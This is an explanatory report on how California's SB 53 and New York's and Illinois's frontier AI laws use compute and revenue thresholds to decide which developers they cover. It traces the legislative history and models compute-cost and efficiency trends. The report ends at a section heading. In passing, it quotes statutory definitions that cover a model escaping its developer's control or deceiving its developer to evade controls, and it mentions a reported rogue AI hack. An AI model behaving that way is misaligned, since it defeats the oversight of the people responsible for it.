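# Developer revenue thresholds in frontier AI laws as a hedge against mistaken compute forecasts

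## What the California and New York laws require, and of whom

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to developers of the AI models that take the most computation to build. These developers must publish information about their models and report serious incidents to the state. Large developers must also write down how they manage the risk of catastrophe and follow what they wrote. Neither law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version, much closer to California's law, on March 27, 2026. Illinois adopted a third, similar law in July 2026.

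The California and New York laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year have the heaviest duties.

### Training compute as a stand-in for risk

An AI model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's output, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for speed in operations per second.

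For a language model that uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the legal threshold of 10^26. On 25,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 10^26 operations take ten million seconds, or about 116 days.

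The laws are meant to guard against catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Nobody can measure the probability of such an incident for a model that does not exist yet, and testing a finished model takes access, time and judgement. Legislators therefore use a proxy, a quantity that they can measure and expect to rise and fall with the risk. The case for using compute rests on what researchers call scaling laws, under which models trained with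 more compute tend to have better capabilities (Curl, 2025, *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*).

SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs the state's Department of Technology to favour definitions that let a developer know early whether it is covered, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. Compute gives developers early notice because they plan and pay for training runs in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to verify. Curl gives the example of Alibaba, which did not disclose how much compute it used to train its Qwen models, so neither regulators nor firms that build on Qwen can tell whether those models exceed the threshold. Revenue is easier to check from outside, at least for companies that publish accounts.

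A proxy is over-inclusive if it covers firms or models that do not pose the risk the law is aimed at, such as a retailer that adapts a big model to answer customers' questions. It is under-inclusive if it misses ones that do, such as a dangerous model trained cheaply. A model-based trigger, such as the 10^26 compute threshold, depends on a property of the model, while an entity-based trigger, such as the $500 million revenue test, depends on a property of the company.

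A company is a large developer only if it meets both the compute and revenue triggers. A company that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $600 million a year is in the upper tier. One with the same model and $200 million in revenue is in the lower tier. A third, with $50 billion in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, has no obligations under either law, however capable that model is. The revenue test moves the second company to the lower tier but cannot bring the third under either law. Such a test can reduce over-inclusion but not under-inclusion, and it increases under-inclusion when a small firm's model is dangerous.

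### Who counts as a developer, and as a large one

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 2 × 10^25 in later reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model. The law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that work after the original run can also put a model over the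 threshold in New York.

The total excludes inference compute, which is the computation used to run a finished model, even when the model reasons at length before it answers. The text also does not mention the compute used for the "teacher" model in distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Curl points out that the small model can rival its teacher while using far less compute. He suggests that officials may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's, but concedes that tracing it would be difficult.

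A frontier developer is a person (which includes a company) that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and that has used or intends to use enough compute to exceed the threshold. A firm can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run. The words "has trained" also suggest that it remains one afterwards.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. The revenue need not come from AI, so a frontier developer with no sales is large if its parent is a retailer with revenues above $500 million. The revenue of an outside investor that has a stake in the developer but no control over it does not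 count. Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in spring 2027 does not become large until January 2028.

Many companies fine-tune open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for their own purposes. It is unclear whether this makes a company a frontier developer if the base model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Curl thinks that it seems to under the statute, since the total includes the original run as well as later changes. On that reading, Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, might technically qualify if it fine-tuned a large enough version for customer service. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay written in the weeks when the bill was pending, takes the opposite view. It stresses that the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute *the person* has used, so a company adapting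 somebody else's model has used only the small amount needed for its own fine-tuning. A reader replied beneath the essay, quoting the sentence about the original training run and asking why that run would not count.

The narrower reading fits the California wording better, because the phrase about the person's own use would otherwise add little. But that phrase refers back to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which include the cumulative count, so this is arguable. New York's text is nearly identical, and practitioners are cautious about it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) treats companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models as outside the law, which leaves fine-tuning open. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to assess whether they are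 covered. Counting the base model's compute brings firms like Airbnb under the law, but Curl warns that ignoring it could let application developers such as Cursor and Harvey offer near-frontier capabilities with little oversight. As a compromise, he proposes counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business.

### Duties and penalties

The table sorts the main duties by tier. New York's column describes the amended act.

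| Duty | Who owes it | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
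| No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | Yes | No such section | Yes |
| Published frontier AI framework, with yearly review | Large only | Yes | Yes | From January 1, 2028 |
| Summaries of risk assessments in the transparency report | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes, in machine-readable form |
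| Summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Large only | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or a schedule the state agrees to |
| Anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers | Large only | Yes | No such section | Yes |
| Disclosure statement and a share of the state's costs | Large only | No | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
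| Independent audit | Large only | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |

The basic transparency report gives the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. It does not include information about the model's dangers. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Under these laws, the public therefore learns about a model's risks only if the developer's revenue is above the threshold or the developer volunteers the information.

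The main requirement in the upper tier is the framework, in which a developer explains, among other things, how it decides that a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. In its analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. However, once a developer has published a framework, it must comply with it, and failure to do so is a violation punishable by a fine.

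Developers in the lower tier must also report critical safety incidents, but the term is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by tampering with model weights, theft of the weights, or loss of control of a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The only incident that counts without actual harm is when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, thought this was a mistake. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, so the revenue test cannot explain that gap.

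Both laws impose some duties on all frontier developers, but their penalty clauses cover only large ones. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. A smaller one that publishes no transparency report, hides an incident or misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53's penalty clause. In New York, section 1427 of the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also names only large developers, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists the fines among the provisions that apply to all frontier developers. Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, notes that the act reserves civil enforcement for large developers. Illinois also limits its penalties to large developers.

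The exception is California's whistleblower protection, which can be enforced against frontier developers on either side of the revenue threshold. An employee responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue any frontier developer that retaliates, ask a court for a quick order to stop the retaliation, and recover attorney's fees after winning. Otherwise, the revenue test determines both who must write a framework and who can be fined for breaking the rules that formally bind every developer above the compute threshold.

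When a company passes both tests, most duties still apply only to its frontier models. A large developer's framework has to cover only those models, and it must publish a transparency report only when it deploys one of them or a substantially modified version. If the same company releases a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, California encourages but does not require it to report critical incidents involving that model. The whistleblower rules are again broader because they define catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, so a safety employee at a frontier developer is also protected when warning about a smaller model.

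### How New York and Illinois differ, and where the laws stand

New York's amended definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer, a large frontier developer and an affiliate match California's almost word for word. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did, whereas California allows 15 days from discovery. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As Cooley notes, the amendments removed the original act's own whistleblower protections and limited the law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Universities in the state are exempt for academic research.

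New York also added a form of registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must list the company's contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services keeps a public list of the filers and divides its running costs among them. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day. The office can also write rules to implement the act, while SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power.

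Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), combines parts of the California and New York laws. It takes the 72-hour deadline, the filing requirement and the higher fines from New York and keeps whistleblower protections like California's. It also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no earlier state law did, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its definition of a frontier developer drops California's phrase about the compute that "the person has used", which slightly weakens the argument that a company fine-tuning another firm's model falls outside the definition.

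As of early December 2026, only California's law is in effect, and it has been since January 1. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, both take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois framework and audit duties do not begin until January 1, 2028. SB 315 gives no separate starting date for basic transparency reports, so these presumably begin in 2027. A federal proposal from June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft with uncertain prospects.

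By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Legislature has to adopt any changes. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that Newsom also told state agencies, in an executive order of September 18, 2026, to prepare recommendations by November 16 on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting.

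## Why lawmakers added a revenue test

California and New York first proposed tests based on spending rather than revenue. California's first frontier AI bill, in 2024, used the cost of training a model, and New York's original RAISE Act used a developer's spending on computation. California added a revenue test to SB 53 in July 2025 and raised the revenue threshold fivefold less than two months later. New York adopted the higher threshold in 2026.

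| Date | Bill | Compute condition | Money condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | SB 1047, as introduced | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | None |
| June 2024 | SB 1047, amended | Over 10^26 operations | Training cost over $100 million |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act, as passed | Over 10^26 operations | Over $5 million in compute on one model and over $100 million in total |
| July 8, 2025 | SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | None |
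| July 16, 2025 | SB 53, committee amendments | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $100 million |
| September 5, 2025 | SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million, for the upper tier only |
| March 2026 | RAISE Act, amended | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million, for the upper tier only |

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, which Senator Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required much more of developers than SB 53 does. They would have had to write a safety protocol before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and, starting in 2028, pass an outside audit. The bill would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

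The first version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to any model of "similar or greater performance". *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an article by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that critics worried that many models would soon pass the compute threshold and that the performance clause would gradually cover smaller models as they caught up. Wiener deleted the clause, kept the threshold and added a second condition. Under the amended text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the computation also had to cost more than $100 million for a model to be covered. Developers would estimate this cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training.

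The two conditions coincide when computation costs $1 per 10^18 operations, because 10^26 operations then cost exactly $100 million. Below that price, the cost condition is the harder one to meet:

compute needed for coverage = the larger of 10^26 operations and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

At 25 cents per 10^18 operations, for example, a model would need more than 4 × 10^26 operations to fall under the bill. The cost test would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold automatically as computing became cheaper, separately from the yearly inflation adjustment to the $100 million.

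In its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognized that the compute threshold might become too high or too low. Better data and model designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of critical harm. Or models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and testing them rigorously might make no sense once models a thousand times larger existed. The committee's amendments let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, change the compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold. The committee wrote that the Legislature might have to lower the cost threshold itself if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of this size proved dangerous.

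Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection to the threshold was that it would cover too little, whereas the critics Wiener had tried to satisfy thought the bill would cover too much. Newsom wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting.

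A revenue test does not meet either objection, since it depends on neither a model's capabilities nor its use.

### The working group's advice on thresholds

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which includes a chapter on how to decide which companies a law should cover.

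The group distinguished thresholds based on the developer (such as its headcount or revenue), the cost of building the model (including training compute), the model's measured capabilities, and its impact (such as how many businesses use it). It advised policymakers to choose among them based on the law's purpose. An exemption based on headcount or revenue may be appropriate if they want to encourage startups, but it may make more sense to classify developers by how their models perform in tests of dangerous capabilities if the goal is to discourage misuse of those capabilities.

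The group concluded that cost-based thresholds, including those based on training compute, "should not be used alone". It considered compute an imperfect predictor of risk and thought the right threshold might change often. It suggested that compute might work best as an easy first filter for choosing which companies to scrutinize more closely. In public comments on the group's draft, some respondents called compute thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly.

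The group was also sceptical of company size as a test, and called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" in the current AI industry. Small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by a conventional measure such as headcount. A size threshold can also cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

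SB 53 avoids the second problem by combining revenue with compute, but the first problem remains. Revenue is also an odd second stage for a filter. The group wanted the first stage to find companies that might deserve a closer look, and a company's sales are a poor guide to what its model can do.

### From $100 million to $500 million

On July 8, 2025, SB 53 still had no revenue test. Its duties applied to any developer that had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Even so, the bill was aimed at rich companies. The attorney general could have redefined "large developer" by regulation, but only to cover "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". If poorer developers, or ones far behind the frontier, were found to pose substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to report this to the Legislature and propose a remedy. Extending the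 definition to those developers would have required a new law.

Anthropic, a company that the bill would regulate, suggested the first revenue figure. On July 7, in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), it proposed a transparency law for the largest developers and invited startups to suggest a cutoff. The examples it had discussed internally included annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or research and development or capital spending on the order of $1 billion a year. Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at either number.

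Nine days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that Wiener had agreed to add a requirement of more than $100 million in annual gross revenue to the definition of a large developer. The committee cited Anthropic's post as the source of the figure. The amendment left out the spending alternative, so a laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on research but had $50 million in revenue would have been exempt, however much compute it used.

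The September 5 amendments raised the figure to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis for the September 11 hearing, listed the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The amendments also removed independent audits, took away the attorney general's power to redefine who was covered, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

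Neither analysis gives a basis for the $500 million figure. The September analysis does not estimate what compliance would cost a company with $200 million in revenue, or count the developers between the old and new figures. The $100 million figure can be traced to a source, but only to an example from internal discussions. The record supports, at most, the conclusion that $500 million was a concession, and the analysis does not identify who asked for it or explain why the Legislature settled on that amount.

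Anthropic has since adopted the same revenue figure. Its June 2026 proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, would cover developers that use more than 10^25 training operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The proposal came after SB 53, so it could not have been the source of the law's figure. It also counts only revenue from AI, whereas the state laws count all revenue.

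The September amendments changed the revenue test from a condition for being covered at all to a line between two levels of duty. This tightened the bill for some developers and relaxed it for others. Under the July amendments, a developer with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue would have fallen outside the definition of a large developer, and so outside the bill's main duties. The September version put that developer in a new lower tier. It also moved a developer with $200 million in revenue from the full set of duties to the basic one.

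### New York's change of test

The New York Legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 had a revenue test. It defined a large developer as a company that had spent more than $5 million on computation for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total on training such models. In March 2026, a chapter amendment (New York's term for a bill that revises a newly signed law) replaced these spending conditions with California's $500 million revenue threshold.

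The change exempts some companies from the heaviest duties and subjects others to them. A startup with no sales that had spent $150 million on computation for a single frontier model would have been a large developer under the original test. The amended act puts it in the lower tier unless its affiliates have enough revenue. A company with $600 million in revenue that trained its only frontier model for $60 million would have been too small for the original test but now has the full set of duties. The second case becomes more likely as computing gets cheaper.

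There is strong evidence that New York wanted to match California, although most of it comes from the law's text and general statements about the law. New York adopted nearly identical definitions and brought other provisions closer to California's. For example, the original act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendment cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. When Governor Hochul announced the signing in December 2025, she said the law built on California's framework and created a unified benchmark among leading technology states.

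State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the New York law, called it the strongest AI safety law in the country. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support while asking for federal legislation. None of these statements explains why revenue is a better measure than spending, or why the threshold should be $500 million. If the aim was to have one definition in both states, New York did not need a separate reason for the figure, but California had not given one.

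### Which reasons lawmakers gave

The official record best supports the explanation that lawmakers wanted to spare small companies. This aim goes back to SB 1047's cost test. Senator Wiener said at the time, "We're not looking to cover startups", as quoted in Transformer's newsletter article *Wiener*. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), an open letter to Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he wrote that his commitment to avoid "unintentionally sweeping in startups" had motivated the $100 million requirement.

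The committee gave this reason for SB 53 as well. In July 2025 it wrote that the revenue test would keep the bill from placing undue burdens on smaller startups. In September it described the companies above the line as "better-resourced" and said that the two tiers let the bill require more of them while keeping a minimum for everyone else. This argument is about who can afford to comply and does not depend on small companies' models being safe.

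In the findings that open the act in AGORA's copy, the Legislature credits California's lead in AI to "companies large and small". It also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. With the exemption, the Legislature therefore chose to leave that risk for later. The July version of the bill was meant to manage it through the attorney general's reports.

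Anthropic went further in its letter of support for SB 53, which the September analysis reproduces. It argued that smaller companies are "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The first claim is plausible for small companies in general, but it is a weak argument for the revenue test. The test only affects companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and by the law's own measure those companies develop powerful models. In a later post about its compliance with the act, Anthropic mentioned only the burden on smaller companies.

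The official record also gives answering opponents as a reason, but only for the increase to $500 million. It is unclear which opponents the increase was meant to satisfy. After the September amendments, three business groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) wrote a joint letter asking for SB 53 to focus on "model risk, not developer size". They quoted the working group's warning that size thresholds may miss key players such as DeepSeek. A higher revenue threshold exempts more developers from the framework duties, so the increase made this complaint stronger.

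These groups have an interest in the matter because their members include large technology companies that would have duties their smaller competitors would not. But they read the working group's advice accurately. When the committee explained the revenue amendment in July, it quoted the passage on the limits of compute and left out the warning about company size.

There is much less evidence for the remaining reason, that revenue protects against a compute threshold that becomes outdated. The clearest version comes from MultiState and concerns the 2024 cost test, which it presents as a response to the worry that many models would soon exceed 10^26 operations. Wiener came close to saying this in his letter, which explains that the bill included the cost condition to make sure that it "remains focused on only the largest and most powerful models". But when he answered Y Combinator's complaint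 that a fixed number would not keep up with the technology, he pointed to the Frontier Model Division's power to change the number.

The July analysis of SB 53 partly explains why lawmakers added a revenue test. The committee noted the working group's view that compute alone is an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate, and wrote that Wiener had agreed to add a second threshold "in response to these concerns". The passage it quoted from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends watching for rapid changes in how developers use compute. The official record therefore links the revenue test to doubts about the compute threshold, including doubts about its future. The record does not include the argument that a revenue test would keep smaller companies out of the upper tier if training with 10^26 operations became cheap.

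Wiener's description of the bill's purpose suggests a reason for the revenue test. In his statement for the July analysis, he described the companies above 10^26 operations as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and said that the bill focused only on "well-resourced AI companies at the frontier". An analysis prepared for the California Legislature later in the session repeated this description. At the time, the compute threshold selected rich companies because only they could afford to cross it. If the price of computation falls far enough, this will no longer be true, and the revenue test will keep the heaviest duties on the companies that Wiener had in mind. This is a reasonable account of what the test does, but it is an inference that lawmakers added it for this reason.

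In September, when the committee wrote directly about the compute threshold ageing, it was worried about the opposite mistake, that the threshold would miss dangerous models. It observed that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less compute to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. A revenue test can't fix this because it can only narrow coverage. The committee relied instead on the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, which may propose new numbers or new definitions based on capabilities or other factors.

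## What a fixed compute threshold assumes about the future

When lawmakers fix a threshold at 10^26 operations, they make three forecasts, knowingly or not. They forecast how much more efficient training will become, which is the committee's worry, how fast computation will get cheaper, and whether a model's capabilities will keep coming mainly from its training rather than from the computation it uses afterwards. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number in October 2023, before the state bills, to decide which developers had to report to the federal government.

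Each forecast can be wrong in either direction.

| Forecast | Error that causes over-inclusion | Error that causes under-inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | It falls faster than expected, and many small firms can afford 10^26 operations | It falls more slowly, and developers put their effort into better methods and stay below the line |
| Algorithmic efficiency | It rises more slowly than expected, and models just over the line are less capable than lawmakers thought | It rises faster, and a dangerous model needs far fewer than 10^26 operations |
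| Source of capability | Training compute matters more than expected, the leaders move far above 10^26, and the line catches models well behind them | More capability comes from inference compute or other work that the law does not count |

Whether the first row shows over-inclusion depends on the law's purpose. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help somebody build a biological weapon, it is as dangerous when training cost $16 million as when it cost $139 million, and the law should cover both developers. Covering the developer who spent less is a mistake only if such models prove harmless, or if the law is meant for rich companies at the frontier, as Wiener described SB 53.

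### The price of 10^26 operations

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour. Reaching the threshold therefore takes

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $139 million. If the price of an operation falls by 35 percent a year, the cost after five years is

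$139 million × 0.65^5 ≈ $16 million

The speed, the rent and the yearly fall in cost are all assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the last one. After five years, the cost is about $46 million if it falls 20 percent a year, but if it falls 50 percent a year it is $4.3 million, which a startup could pay out of an early funding round.

Supply is growing quickly too. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The price of renting chips won't necessarily fall, since buyers can absorb the new ones, but the added supply means more companies could run a training job of this size.

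The legal definition also makes the threshold cheaper to reach. It counts "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of precision, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as much as multiplying two 16-bit numbers. Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that chips have usually run 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, and that the ratio is 4.4 on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. On the older chips, a developer that switches to 8-bit training could therefore reach 10^26 operations for about $70 million instead of $139 million, without necessarily getting a better model.

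Renting computation for one training run is only part of a developer's costs, which also include staff, data and a great deal of computation for experiments. A newcomer will therefore probably reach the threshold later than a forecast based only on the price of computation would predict.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by the compute it saves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that an innovation such as better filtering of training data reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Such an innovation also lets a developer reach a higher level with the same compute.

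Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put many different benchmarks on a single scale of capability and estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for the capability that once took 10^26 operations is

10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year

10^26 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations after two years

The next table combines this with the assumed 35 percent fall in price.

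| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations for the original capability | Cost of the original capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | 10^26 | $139 million |
| 1 | $90 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | $15 million |
| 2 | $59 million | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |

The cost of crossing the compute threshold falls by a little over half in two years, while the cost of the capability it was meant to mark falls by almost 99 percent. A fixed threshold can therefore cover an inefficient firm with a mediocre model while missing an efficient firm with a better one. A revenue test can relieve the first firm of the heaviest duties, but it cannot make the law cover the second.

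This calculation is unreliable over long periods. After five years, it would put the cost of the original capability at about $2,000. One reason for doubt is that the savings from many improvements depend on scale, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design that activates only part of the model for each token cuts compute by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If real methods behave like this, the savings shrink in smaller runs, and the figure of 2.8 × 10^24 is too low.

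Some estimates are much higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, another LessWrong post, suggests that the compute needed to match a capability somebody else has already reached might fall sixtyfold per year. That would bring 10^26 down to 1.7 × 10^24 in a year. A commenter objected that the result depends on models such as Grok 3 and Llama, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Without those models, the commenter expected a figure close to earlier estimates. This is a good objection to using the figure to measure how fast the best methods improve. But the faster rate still matters for a legal threshold whenever the first model to show a dangerous capability is inefficient, because other developers could then match it with far less compute.

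### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Developers train such reasoning models by using reinforcement learning to reward chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. The trained models then produce long chains for each question.

The laws count the operations used for reinforcement learning but not those used to generate long answers. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a model with one trillion parameters uses about 10^15 operations for an answer of 500 tokens and 10^17 for one of 50,000. The longer answer may be much better, but producing it doesn't change the model's legal status. A billion answers of that length would take about 10^26 operations, which equals the threshold for training.

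Wiener introduced SB 1047 seven months before o1 came out, so reasoning models surprised anyone who had relied on the bill's compute threshold. Surprise is a weaker excuse for SB 53, because legislators kept the same threshold even though reasoning models had been on the market for a year by September 2025.

The best data on how these models broke the old pattern come from the AI companies. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning (lower is better). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to OpenAI, which had published its own record in November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, gives the figures for both companies, along with scores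 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which had almost the same loss, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, whose loss was clearly lower than o3's. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so it only makes sense to compare losses within a company.

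These figures show that capability can rise a lot while the result of pretraining stays the same. They are weaker evidence against the legal threshold, because reinforcement learning also takes compute and the laws count it. The loss figures don't show how much compute o3's reinforcement learning took. If it took a great deal, total training compute could still have tracked capability fairly well.

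Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. It links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, though the link is loose because April 2024 is five months before o1 was released. Whatever the cause, a forecast based on the earlier trend would have underestimated later capabilities.

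### The Claude models below the threshold

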